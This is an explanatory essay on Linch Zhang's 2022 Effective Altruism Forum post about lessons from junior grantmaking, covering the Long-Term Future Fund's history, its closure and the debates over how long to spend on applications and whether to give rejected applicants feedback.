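# Linch Zhang's "Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker" and the debate about it

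## What did Linch Zhang write, and what was the Long-Term Future Fund?

*Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, by Linch Zhang, is an essay about how grantmakers in the effective altruism movement decide which projects to fund. Zhang posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 23 May 2022. By then they had spent four months evaluating applications part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund. The essay lists eleven lessons, most of them unwelcome to applicants and several unwelcome to grantmakers.

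Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find out which uses of money and time do the most good. They compare causes as well as individual charities, so work on global poverty, farm animal welfare and preventing human extinction competes for some of the same donors. Many, but not all, members hold a view called longtermism, which says that improving the long-run future is among the most important things people can do today because so many people may live in it. In practice, longtermist funders mostly try to prevent catastrophes, especially those that advanced AI or pandemics might cause.

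### The fund and its decisions

The Long-Term Future Fund was the longtermist arm of EA Funds, a service for donors who prefer to let a committee choose which projects to fund. The committee members, called fund managers, evaluated applications and recommended grants. Their stated purpose was to address global catastrophic risks and promote longtermist ideas, which Zhang (2023) repeated in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*.

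Most of the fund's grants were small and went to individuals, small projects and new organisations. Asya Bergal (2023), who chaired the fund from February 2021, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund was among the first to make small grants to individuals. The recipients she singled out included Manifold Markets, a site where users bet on forecasts; Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety; and SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

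Applications first went through triage. The Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund, estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund rejected about 40% of its applications at this stage, while the Animal Welfare Fund rejected less than 5% of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* best describes the next steps. One manager, the principal investigator, assessed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave the application a score between −5 and +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

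That threshold is a numerical version of what grantmakers call the bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. A marginal grant is one whose expected value is close to the bar, so the funder could either approve or reject it.

Strictly speaking, the managers only recommended grants. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published its choices for April 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, still had to complete its own checks on every grant.

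In practice, an application often received only one score. By 2023, a single manager looked at most applications and the chair gave them a brief second look. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time.

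Nearly everyone did this work alongside another job. According to Bergal, managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field.

### Growth and closure

When Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and took applications in three rounds a year. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. As chair, she opened applications year-round, brought in temporary guest managers, and stopped requiring every recipient to accept public reporting. From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant barely changed, at $35,000 to $38,000, but the fund had many more decisions to make. One manager estimated in September 2023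 that the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff handled some 250 grants a year.

Over its life, from 2017 to August 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. It made roughly a third of them in the twelve months from March 2022, when Zhang was writing. The essay therefore describes the fund when its volume was growing fast and it had not yet adapted to the workload.

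The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure on 11 August 2026, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Parikh, who led the fund by then, wrote that he and the other managers were stepping back, partly because they had other work they valued more. They set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. The successor's narrower name matches the old fund's practice, since the old fund had a broadly longtermist remit but had concentrated on AI risk for some years. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can treated the successor as a new fund and declined to rely on its earlier evaluation of the old one.

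### Zhang's position in May 2022

Zhang started around mid-January 2022 as one of Bergal's guest managers, and had also recently begun making some grants elsewhere. Their full-time job was at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Most of the grants they had made were in forecasting, a field they knew from working on COVID-19 forecasts before joining Rethink Priorities. Before that, they were a programmer at Google and Impossible Foods.

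Zhang acknowledged learning the lessons mainly by consulting senior grantmakers and other advisers, and secondarily by thinking the problems through in the abstract, rather than by watching their own grants succeed or fail. They also said that very few of the ideas were original. Bergal, Parikh and Max Daniel were among those who reviewed the draft.

This makes the essay a fairly good record of what experienced EA funders believed in spring 2022. It is much weaker evidence that they were right, because Zhang reports no results from any grant.

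Zhang later became a permanent manager and by September 2023 was working for the fund nearly full-time. In August 2023 they published a second post, on adverse selection, which the 2022 essay doesn't mention. Adverse selection here means that projects still seeking money tend to be worse than they look, because better-informed funders have already refused them.

### The occasion: plentiful money and unexplained rejections

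Thirteen days before Zhang's essay, William MacAskill (2022), a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), took stock of the movement's sudden wealth in *EA and the current funding situation*. He remembered about a dozen people working in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's in 2013 and living on baguettes and hummus. By 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it. The Future Fund, which distributed FTX money, hoped to grant between $100 million and $1 billion that year. MacAskill estimated that EA funders would have to spend about $2 billion a year just to use up the return on their assets.

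Grants were hard to get even with this much money available. The Future Fund had rejected over 95% of the applications to its recent open call, and MacAskill thought people who made ambitious plans and then got no funding might feel disappointed or even resentful.

The comments under his post supported his view. One reader wanted funders to tell applicants why they had failed, even if only with a short tag such as "out of scope", "too expensive" or "worth resubmitting". This reader argued that without reasons, resentment builds up, weak proposals never improve, and people with harmful projects go on to the next funder believing the first was simply a bad match. Another reader had found the silence over several of their projects incredibly frustrating, and said that applicants who can pass on one funder's objections save the next funder time. Zhang joined the thread about four hours after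 publishing the lessons, and said they had written them partly to correct misconceptions seen there and elsewhere on the forum.

That abundance ended in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. Bergal recalled that the fund then received more applications while the field had less money, which made each decision harder and more important. In late August 2023, Zhang and Parikh (2023) asked the public for donations in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. Two weeks later, the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the fund, which Open Philanthropy's matching increased to about $3.3 million. This change in funding matters when reading the lessons now, because Zhang wrote them when attention was scarcer than money.

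### The eleven lessons

Zhang classed six of the lessons as important. In the first, "ex ante" means judged on what the funder knows when making the decision.

1. The top grants are far better than the marginal grants, even ex ante.
2. All grantmakers are extremely busy.
3. When funders reject a project that falls within their scope, the usual reason is the applicant, or person-project fit (how well this applicant suits this project).
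4. Some of a grantmaker's most valuable work looks nothing like evaluating applications.
5. Most grantmakers spend little time on any one application, and they are right to.
6. Detailed feedback to applicants rarely repays the time it takes.

The other five Zhang called less important.

7. The time of people who work in EA is worth a very great deal.
8. Evaluating grants makes less direct difference than Zhang had first assumed.
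9. Recipients often feel grateful to the grantmaker, and they should not.
10. A grantmaker in EA who wants to do the most good cannot avoid conflicts of interest.
11. Acceptance and rejection rates can easily mislead.

The last of these applies to the fund's own figures. It funded 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the year starting March 2022, but this doesn't necessarily mean it had become more lenient, because the applicants may have changed too.

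Zhang thought the lessons applied most to longtermist grants and less to "meta" grants, which fund the growth of the EA movement itself. The difference was largest for the advice on feedback. Zhang had no experience with grants for animal welfare or global health. Most of their own grants were in forecasting, but they did not think the lessons applied better there than in other longtermist fields. They were speaking only for themselves, not for the fund, Rethink Priorities, or the people who had advised them.

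The advice to spend little time on applications and feedback also assumes that the grantmaker is competent and that the movement is not badly wrong about what matters. Zhang conceded that either assumption could be false, but thought that spending longer on individual applications would not fix either problem. Poor grantmakers can learn that they are doing badly from senior colleagues, the wider community, or a careful review of past grants, and a movement with the wrong priorities needs research into what its priorities should be.

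Zhang wrote the essay mainly to inform readers, but ended with two suggestions. Some readers might try grantmaking themselves, for instance by spotting a project that ought to exist, finding someone to run it and introducing that person to a funder. Zhang also suggested that applicants aim for an outstanding project, since one that is just good enough to win a grant is worth much less.

### Reception

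The essay scored 367 on the forum, where readers vote posts up or down, while MacAskill's has 569. Some comments expressed thanks and others raised objections, many of them about feedback, conflicts of interest and why the managers were part-time. One reader who was about to start a job in grantmaking found the essay helpful, and it seems to have been used since then to help people new to the work.

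Bergal called the essay a "great post" in August 2023, though her praise is not quite independent because she had reviewed the draft. She had stopped requiring detailed public reports on the fund's grants, hoping that individual managers would write about their work unprompted. They mostly did not, and Zhang's essay was the exception she could name. A December 2023 post titled "Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor" is among the posts that link back to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*.

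People were still reading the essay in March 2026. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, James Ozden (2026) wrote about the strain of refusing good groups and about people who laugh harder at a funder's jokes. When a reader mentioned Zhang's essay as a possible companion piece, Ozden replied that it had "definitely inspired" him. Ozden works in a field that Zhang had disclaimed any knowledge of, and his grants affect millions of animals as well as people.

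Later that month, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) published *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, which gives advice to a newcomer and recommends Zhang's essay as the best thing to read on grantmaking. Zhang's essay also loosely inspired the title. Stein-Perlman had asked various grantmakers what else to read, and they had little to suggest.

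## Should grantmakers spend little time on each application?

Zhang thought so, and believed that most grantmakers already did. They saw junior grantmakers, themselves included, make the mistake of agonising over particular grants. Zhang argued against this using three of the other lessons: grants differ greatly in quality, grantmakers have very little time, and grantmakers have better uses for that time than evaluating applications. Zhang also made a claim about which applications are worth studying.

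### The argument

To show how much grants differ, Zhang quoted two other grantmakers. One thought the top tenth of their grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. The other, at the EA Infrastructure Fund (a sister fund), credited more than half of their impact to the best quarter of their grants. This implies only that the average grant in the best quarter does more than three times as much good as the average grant in the rest. Both grantmakers were giving opinions of their own work, without measured results to support them.

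Zhang was short of time and had little energy left for grantmaking, despite working fewer hours than their colleagues. So they accepted that a grantmaker should sometimes move on even when another hour would improve a decision about thousands of dollars, because that hour is worth more elsewhere.

"Elsewhere" could mean active grantmaking, where the grantmaker thinks of a project that should exist and persuades someone to run it. It could mean advising the strongest applicants, sparing the best grantees delay and stress, advertising to attract people who would not otherwise apply, or even doing less grantmaking and more research or other direct work. Zhang had also come to think that evaluation makes less difference than it seems to, because if one funder misses an excellent application, another will probably fund it. Approving such an application mostly saves other people time, while persuading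 a capable outsider to start something new may lead to work that would never have happened otherwise.

Long study rarely changes the decision on good applications, which should be funded anyway, or bad ones, which should not. Zhang divided the remaining, marginal grants into two kinds. Some could do a great deal of good or a great deal of harm, and the funder doesn't know which. The others are not very important, and further study would place them slightly above or below the funding bar. Zhang thought most marginal grants were of the second kind, and that for the vast majority of all grants, more investigation would not make the right decision any clearer.

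### What an hour of study is worth

The value of studying an application depends heavily on the stakes. As an invented example, suppose a project asks for $30,000, and is equally likely to be worth $3,000 more or $3,000 less than spending the same money on a project that only just merits funding. Funding it without further study gains nothing on average. If five hours of study would settle the question, the funder would have a half chance of gaining $3,000 by funding the project, and would otherwise decline and lose nothing. The average gain is $1,500, or $300 per hour of study.

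If the stakes are $120,000 either way, the same five hours gain $60,000 on average, or $12,000 an hour. If study settles the question only one time in ten, the gain falls to $1,200 an hour, which is still four times the figure for the unimportant grant.

A $30,000 grant that achieves nothing wastes only $30,000, so a project can fall $120,000 short only by doing harm. The applications most worth studying are therefore those that might backfire. Stein-Perlman also makes an exception for such projects, but otherwise argues that where evaluators are scarce, a funder who insists on serious investigation will miss great opportunities and should sometimes fund a project after a quick look. The exception covers projects that could do large damage beyond the wasted money. Stein-Perlman adds that this advice is for people who are reasonably competent, can investigate quickly or consult someone who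 knows more, and are hard to exploit.

Whether $1,200 an hour is a lot depends on what else the grantmaker could do with the time. Stein-Perlman compares finding a new project with correcting a decision near the bar. If a grantmaker finds a $1 million project that does ten times as much good per dollar as the bar requires, it produces $10 million of value. The money would otherwise have produced $1 million, so the gain is $9 million. Getting funding for a $1 million project at 1.5 times the bar gains $500,000, as does blocking one at half the bar, so finding the new project does 18 times as much good as either.

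The calculation assumes that the project would not have got the money without the grantmaker, that the money would otherwise have gone to something exactly at the bar, and that the figure of ten already allows for whatever else the people running the project could have done. It also compares one success with one corrected decision, leaving out how long each takes and how often the search fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search takes 500 hours. If it were certain to produce the $9 million, it would be worth $18,000 an hour. If one search in ten succeeds, it is worth $1,800 an hour, which is still six times the value of studying the unimportant grant but only 1.5 times the value of studying the dangerous one. On these numbers, Zhang's advice holds up well for most marginal grants. For the risky ones, the comparison is much closer and depends on how good the grantmaker is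 at finding projects.

### Is it fair to applicants?

The conclusion made Zhang sad, because people trying hard to improve the long-term future were not getting the careful consideration they "in some sense rightfully deserve". Zhang's own employer had struggled to get funding, though Zhang doubted that a longer review would have helped it.

Zhang replied that the policy should be judged by its results for the beings whose lives are at stake, and that the feelings of applicants and grantmakers do not decide the question. In Zhang's view, a grantmaker would be wrong to give up excellent grants for a vague sense of procedural fairness. Zhang allowed that some applicants may strongly prefer a funder who cares about fair procedure, so some funders could openly specialise in offering it.

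This deals with the complaint that quick decisions are unkind. It is weaker if quick decisions also favour some applicants over others, because the funder may then miss good projects as well as hurt people's feelings.

### Readers' objections

The philosopher Michael Plant used Zhang's premises to argue for different staffing. He reasoned that if the best grants stand out so clearly, and grantmakers agree on which they are, less busy people could pick nearly the same ones and also have time for marginal cases and feedback.

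Zhang accepted much of this. Managers at the fund usually agreed, especially about the top grants, though Zhang thought this was partly because the fund tended to choose people with similar judgement. Funders were already lowering their standards for new grantmakers, and Zhang, by their own account, would probably not have qualified two years earlier. But Zhang suspected that Plant's less busy grantmakers had better things to do with their time than he supposed. A funder that did manage to recruit them could also put them to better use making more grants, advising the top recipients or finding new projects.

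Bergal had become less keen on hiring weaker managers for the fund because they took up her time. Sometimes they wanted to reject a grant she thought was really good, or they missed something that made a grant bad. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application, and she was already the bottleneck.

Joel Becker, who had run selection for a competitive programme, found this confusing, because expertise ought to matter less if marginal grants differ little in expected value. Parikh answered that quite a few grants that seem marginal to some people seem harmful to others, particularly to experienced managers. This counts against Zhang's view, because it suggests that more marginal grants are dangerous than a quick reader would notice. But it also supports a short look by an expert over a long look by a novice, so it doesn't help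 Plant much either. Becker proposed, as a compromise, that junior staff learn to spot possible harms and pass only the risky cases to a senior colleague. Bergal thought it quite plausible that some other arrangement would work better than the existing one.

A reader, Yitz, asked whether anyone had tested the claim that more time rarely changes the decision. A funder could write down its first impressions of a set of applications, spend a fixed time on each, and count how often it changed its mind. Nobody in the thread reported doing this, and Zhang had called the claim only a best guess. The test would take little effort, but the funder would also have to weigh each change of mind by what was at stake. In the invented example above, studying the dangerous grant changes the decision far less often than studying the unimportant one, but is still worth four times as much.

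Raphaël S asked why the managers were part-time if making more grants was so important. The best answers came a year later. The fund had trouble hiring, especially in technical AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), because good candidates wanted to continue their own work. Bergal wasn't convinced that people doing good direct work should take on the extra job, and admitted that this made her bad at recruiting them.

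Zhang traced some of the fund's problems to a manager's doubt about whether the fund was a better use of her time than Open Philanthropy. Zhang found the doubt puzzling, since the fifth hour a week at the fund ought to be worth more than the fortieth at her main job. But the doubt follows from the argument about the value of time. A manager who takes that argument seriously will hurry through applications, and may then decide that the remaining hours would be better spent elsewhere too.

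### Short evaluations and slow answers

By 2023 the fund was in effect following Zhang's advice, more from necessity than choice. Many managers worked less than the five hours a week that the fund had historically asked for. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, estimated that the fund had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff for about 250 grants a year. At 2,000 working hours per person, that is 3,000 hours, or roughly 3.4 hours for each of the 878 applications in the year to March 2023. Even if the roughly 40% that failed triage took no time, the rest got less than six hours each on average.

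Habryka guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, about a third as many per person. Zhang thought Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants were 10 to 20 times larger, so one would expect its staff to spend longer on each.

Applicants still waited nearly two months on average. A task that takes a few hours can sit for weeks when the person responsible has five hours a week for it and a full-time job elsewhere. Bergal blamed the fund's structure, saying that managers had no formal boss there, so nobody could count on them, or on her, to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. Rolling applications made this worse because managers could no longer plan around one busy period per round.

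In the fund's public question session in September 2023, Ryan Carey called the malfunction severe. He pointed out that the average response time included many easy decisions, and that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks. As he understood it, some applicants had to send several emails and wait weeks beyond that. Zhang thought his criticism very fair. Parikh did not, because he had heard similar complaints about every established funder in the movement and thought the fund compared well for its size. Abraham Rowe, who had long raised money for nonprofits, guessed that 80% of institutional funders took longer than two months.

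Habryka blamed the delays on a roughly fivefold rise in the number of grants, and expected things to settle down. Another reader replied that a surge lasting between eight months and two years gives an organisation enough time to adapt. That seems right, but the delays are evidence against the fund's staffing and scheduling, not against short evaluations, which ought to make answers faster.

A more serious problem for Zhang's argument is that quick decisions were meant to free time for finding better projects, but the managers seem mostly to have used that time to get through more applications. In September 2023 Lawrence Chan, a new manager, wrote that the fund did little or no active solicitation and could choose only among the applications it received. Zhang told another reader that the fund would have neither the capacity nor the money to look for new grants in the next few weeks.

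The shortage of money also made finding more projects less useful than in 2022, because the fund was already holding applications that would have met its old bar, in the hope of more donations. Daniel Eth, another manager, thought the higher bar had led to more deliberation per grant, since each borderline decision now mattered more. Managers also tended to add scores when an application was close to the threshold or had unusual potential for good or harm. Zhang's essay supports giving extra attention to high-stakes applications, but not to applications just because they are close to the threshold.

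### Who loses when decisions are quick?

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, thought haste had skewed its choices. Managers with very little time relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so the fund found it easy to support people already in effective altruism or the neighbouring rationalist community, and was much less likely to spot promising outsiders. New organisations with large budgets and unfamiliar plans take especially long to assess, so the fund favoured individuals and had a harder time making large grants to ambitious newcomers. It also relied more on Open Philanthropy's opinion.

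Kagan wanted full-time managers with more support, even if they had less expertise, and thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a pool. She acknowledged that she had not done the hiring herself. She had left because she didn't have enough time, and did not return partly because she had grown sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

This is one former manager's account, without figures, but it concerns the weakest point in Zhang's argument. Sorting applications quickly into good, bad and marginal works only if the good ones look good at a glance. When a reader asked about careless proposals, Zhang said managers could usually tell when one came from someone the fund would otherwise support, and would ask for more detail. That's sensible for applicants the managers know, but a stranger with an equally good idea and an equally careless proposal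 may just get a rejection. Active grantmaking doesn't obviously help either, if managers look for people among those they already know.

Giving What We Can, an outside evaluator that advises donors, found the same shortage of capacity but still recommended the fund in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). It cited strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. It wanted the fund to respond faster and keep better records of why it made its grants, and attributed both weaknesses mainly to the difficulty of expanding capacity as applications rose. Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence.

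Its companion report, Townsend's *Evaluation report* (2023), comes close to comparing quick and slow grantmaking. It examined a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which made fewer and larger grants than the Long-Term Future Fund and spent more time on each. How much reasoning Longview recorded seemed to depend largely on the size of the grant, which fits the arithmetic above. Townsend thought the Long-Term Future Fund had more room to improve its processes, but found no clear reason for a donor to prefer either fund for their next dollar.

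Townsend said that the evaluation could not usefully compare the two funds' cost-effectiveness, because they supported different kinds of work and results in this field are so hard to measure. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, since it had helped to create the Longview fund. Slower evaluation of applications may still have had an advantage, though none could be demonstrated.

### Two diagnoses in August 2026

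When Parikh announced the fund's closure, he disagreed that a shortage of "evaluator hours" was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well on AI safety. He cared more about whether the field could notice and act on important considerations that others had underrated. He thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that ability, because full-time grantmakers have little contact with building organisations or doing technical work, and few know an area deeply unless they already had many years of experience in it. Their past commitments can also make it hard for them to change direction. The fund had relied on part-time managers partly for this reason.

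Parikh gave other reasons for leaving. Many other funders had entered the field since 2017, and the work competing for the managers' time now included Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform for pooling funders' decisions. Some of the grants that excited Parikh most, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy, were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These grants took disproportionate time, and he adjusted what he would consider to suit the Centre. More evaluators would not have removed the legal constraints. He closed the fund instead of handing over its name because he thought that its record reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

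EA Funds took the opposite view of staffing when it set up the Transformative AI Fund. It gave the fund a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who had previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation, and began hiring a full-time colleague who would spend over 80% of their time on grantmaking. It followed the model of the Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it credited mainly to that fund's leader going full-time and hiring a strong team.

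The new fund expects most of its grants to be under $150,000, and quick, reliable answers are among its top priorities. Applicants who cannot get money in time may take a safer job or start a PhD, so a delay can end a project that the fund would have approved. EA Funds declined to promise a response time before the team could meet it. It planned to publish figures in quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026.

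Parikh and the new team disagree less than their staffing suggests. He accepts that dedicated staff are a great help with large numbers of small grants, which was most of what the old fund did, and he advises its successor. But he doubts whether such staff will develop the judgement to recognise an unfashionable idea. In response, the new fund keeps applications open to everyone, because it expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be projects it would not have known to ask for. EA Funds treats reading applications as part of the search for excellent projects, whereas Zhang thought it took time away from that search.

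The Transformative AI Fund has no results yet that would settle the matter. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* says it is too early to know how full-time leadership will affect the fund. Giving What We Can plans an evaluation once there are enough grants to review, most likely in early 2027.

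## Why are applicants turned down, and why are they rarely told the reason?

Zhang wrote that many applications were rejected at once because they gave no plausible account of how the project would improve the long-term future. Zhang would not have been surprised if this happened to more than half of them. When managers took an application seriously and still rejected it, the reason was usually the applicant. Some applicants did not seem capable enough in general, and others seemed unsuited to the particular project. Zhang allowed that the managers sometimes vetted badly.

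Poor person-project fit is weak evidence of how well someone would do other work. Someone who submits a badly planned research proposal might make an excellent operations manager or founder. But the fund didn't design its process to discover that, and its managers specialised in judging grants rather than giving career advice.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, August 2023) gives some anonymised cases. In one, an academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was common. Another application had many buzzwords and a few endorsements, but the managers could not see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Perhaps the most common reason on Zhang's list was that the fund had already paid for research by the same person and found the results mediocre.

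In that post, Zhang said that funders reject projects mainly because the expected results don't justify the cost. This is consistent with the 2022 essay, since funders predict results partly from who will do the work. But the explanation applicants hear matters to them, because they can cut a budget more easily than change their record.

Judgements about people can also be wrong. Zhang once started looking into a few minor warning signs about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already paid for the project. As far as Zhang could later tell, none of the worries came true. If managers relied on their own networks, as Kagan said, they may have thought some applicants unsuitable only because they didn't know them.

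### What outsiders wrongly infer

Zhang often heard that the fund did not support some cause or some part of the world. This was rarely true, except for traditional charities helping people today and for fields that another EA funder covered very well. More often, nobody suitable had applied, or nobody had applied at all. Some recipients also preferred not to be named, and between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money Bergal's fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. Zhang advised people to apply even if others in the same field had failed.

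People also asked why the fund supported so few projects from developing countries. Zhang answered in September 2023 that it had received few relevant applications from them. That may be so, but who applies depends on who has heard of the fund, so a region may get few grants even if the fund has no rule against it. Parikh looked briefly at about 200 of the top applications and estimated that 50–60% of the applicants had found the fund through the EA community.

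Acceptance rates mislead for a similar reason. If 30 of 100 applications deserve funding, a fund that judges perfectly accepts 30%. If it receives the same applications the next year plus 100 hopeless ones, it accepts 15% without changing its standards. The fund's own acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30% by March 2023, which could therefore reflect a change in its standards or in the applications it received.

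A fund's acceptance rate is an unreliable guide to how high its bar is. In the comments on *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, a post by the founder of EA Romania, someone at EA Funds estimated from its database that there were about 911 applications and 196 grants in 2023, an acceptance rate of roughly 22%. That year the fund had raised its bar because money was short, but it had also received more spam, and either would lower the rate. The same person put the Future Fund's 2022 rate at about 4%, but thought its bar had been, if anything, substantially lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's in 2023.

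The success rate for all applications also understates a serious applicant's chances. If triage removed 40% of the 878 applications in the year to March 2023, the fund supported about half of the rest. One reader who was considering applying had guessed that the success rate was a tenth of the real one.

### The case against detailed feedback

Zhang likes giving feedback and had previously urged EA organisations to give it to job candidates who narrowly missed out. But Zhang concluded that grantmakers should rarely give detailed feedback, especially to rejected applicants.

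Quick comments from a grantmaker seldom improve a plan, because improving it usually requires understanding it closely and talking to the applicant several times. They can also do harm if an applicant changes course too readily because the advice comes from a funder. Even when a grantmaker puts in the time, the plan seldom becomes a top grant, and the same hours could go into making more grants, making them sooner or attracting better applications. Zhang made an exception for advice to the very best recipients.

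David Manheim replied to a reader that improving a marginal grant by 10% gains only 10% of a small amount. He thought a promising project was worth the effort of improving, but a fundamentally mistaken one warranted at most a general explanation of why it was mistaken.

Zhang was sad about this conclusion. They enjoyed giving feedback, learned from it, and thought responding to someone's work was a basic sign of respect. But they believed that recipients were ultimately there for the money, and that making fewer grants to write more comments would be a "dereliction of duty".

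Zhang also did not think that poor grantmakers should give more feedback, since someone who is bad at choosing projects is probably bad at advising on them too. That seems right about advice, but it is a less convincing argument against giving reasons for a rejection. An applicant who can see that the grantmaker misread the application can correct the mistake or ignore the rejection.

Zhang's case is strongest against trying to turn weak proposals into excellent ones. Most of the people who replied wanted something much smaller.

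### How much could a funder safely say?

David Reinstein wanted funders to give at least some feedback on a project's content, methods and route to impact. He thought longtermists knew so little about which approaches work that finding out was a large part of the value of many projects. A grantmaker has read the proposal more seriously than almost anyone else will, and may know something the applicant doesn't. Their comments can be useful even if they don't transform the plan. Reinstein also wanted applicants to reply briefly, ideally in public, so that the grantmaker and other readers could learn too.

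A public exchange would be risky for some applicants. Zhang favored keeping rejections private partly because publishing them could discourage promising people from applying and give the fund's subjective opinions too much weight. It would also make the fund look as if it were attacking people with less power.

Another reader, RavenclawPrefect, proposed that grantmakers tick a box on a form to give the reason for a rejection. Applicants would benefit from knowing whether the fund thought the project might do harm, found the application confusing, or was deferring to another funder. Zhang pointed out that none of those boxes covered the most common reason, doubt about the applicant.

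Jeroen_W suggested sentences for that case, such as one telling applicants that they lacked expertise in the topic. Others thought such feedback was hard to write without insulting anyone. Yitz would have accepted a little insult in exchange for better information, particularly as the applicant and grantmaker were unlikely to work together. Buck Shlegeris, who made grants for the EA Infrastructure Fund, disagreed because an offended applicant might spend the next five years telling everyone that the grantmaker was a jerk. A grantmaker can reduce that risk by choosing words carefully and asking colleagues to check them, but this takes much longer than writing the sentence.

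Vincent van der Holst replied that silence can be insulting too. EA funders had rejected his venture about four times without feedback, after he and his colleagues had spent probably 50 hours on the proposals. He said he understood why they gave no feedback and wasn't offended, but he planned to apply again and expected another rejection. If he had known why he was rejected, he might have improved the application or not sent it.

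MaxRa suggested sending everyone a list of the ten most common reasons for rejection and letting applicants work out with a friend which ones applied to them. This would protect the grantmaker and take almost no effort. It would help least when the problem is the applicant's own judgement, because that applicant may well pick the wrong reason.

Some readers thought applicants should look for feedback elsewhere, such as from other experts at conferences. Van der Holst eventually got comments at a conference, including from some of the people who had rejected him. But another grantmaker, Larks, did not want annoyed applicants to ambush him there. Zhang distinguished between asking people for advice because they have expertise and asking them because they have money. Guy Raveh answered that knowing what funders value is itself the expertise an applicant needs.

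Zhang preferred feedback that many people could learn from, such as the two funds' public reports on their grants or more posts by grantmakers. This saves time and spares individuals embarrassment. It can help an outsider see what a good application looks like, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with van der Holst's.

### Does the grantmaker know the reason?

*Reflections on applications rejections and feedback* suggests, from experience assessing applicants for the research programme AI Safety Camp, that how long it takes to explain a decision depends on how the programme selects people. Its author used to think explaining should be quick, since whoever made the decision presumably knows the reason.

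If a programme admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, an assessor has to work out why someone failed to finish the assessment, so passing on the reason takes little extra work. If applicants compete for a few places, the assessor skims for the strongest ones, and most of the others are turned down because they don't stand out. An assessor may also have a vague bad feeling about someone, which would take more work to check and would sound harsh in writing. The post therefore recommends that competitive programmes give general feedback, telling everyone how strong the competition was and what it took to succeed.

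Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund could find it hard to explain a rejection, even though the fund had a numerical bar. The bar moved with the supply of money, and a single busy manager might decide after a short look. Zhang's advice to evaluate quickly makes feedback harder to give, because a quick decision can leave the manager without a reason fit to send.

### What a short note would cost

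No funder in this debate published measurements of how long it takes to explain rejections, but the fund's application numbers allow a rough estimate. In the year to March 2023, it left about 615 applications unfunded. Writing a note on each application would have taken about 100 hours at ten minutes per note, or about 300 hours at thirty minutes. That is about 3% or 10% of the roughly 3,000 hours its managers worked a year.

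The fund could have saved some of this time by sending a standard sentence to applicants it rejected at triage. If they accounted for 40% of all applications, about 265 other unsuccessful applicants would remain, and spending thirty minutes on each would take about 130 hours.

Notes can also save time. If a hopeless reapplication takes two hours to handle, ten-minute notes make up for the time spent writing them when one in twelve prevents a reapplication. But managers reject most clearly bad applications quickly. If the reapplication would take only twenty minutes, one in two notes would have to prevent one, which seems unlikely. If one recipient in ten also replied angrily and took up an hour of the grantmaker's time by arguing, the average note would take six minutes more.

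These figures leave out the applicant's time, which is hard to justify given Zhang's view that the time of people in EA is extremely valuable. Van der Holst's 50 hours come to about twelve per application. If a grantmaker's hour is worth ten of an applicant's, a ten-minute note is equivalent to 100 minutes of applicant time, so writing notes is worthwhile if about one in seven prevents a hopeless twelve-hour application. The notes also have to be right, since a mistaken one could end a good project.

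On these assumptions, it looks worthwhile to send a short note to applicants who have put in serious work and are likely to apply again, but not to give everyone detailed advice.

Some funders already give applicants feedback that takes little work. A commenter on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* recalled a rejection in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in this field, explained that the project was not among the top few per cent of rejections and would therefore get no detailed comments. The fund ranked its applications anyway, so the message took no extra work. The recipient gave up that version of the project and still thinks this was right. Innovate UK, a British government funder, gives every bidder, successful or not, the scores and comments of up to five anonymous assessors.

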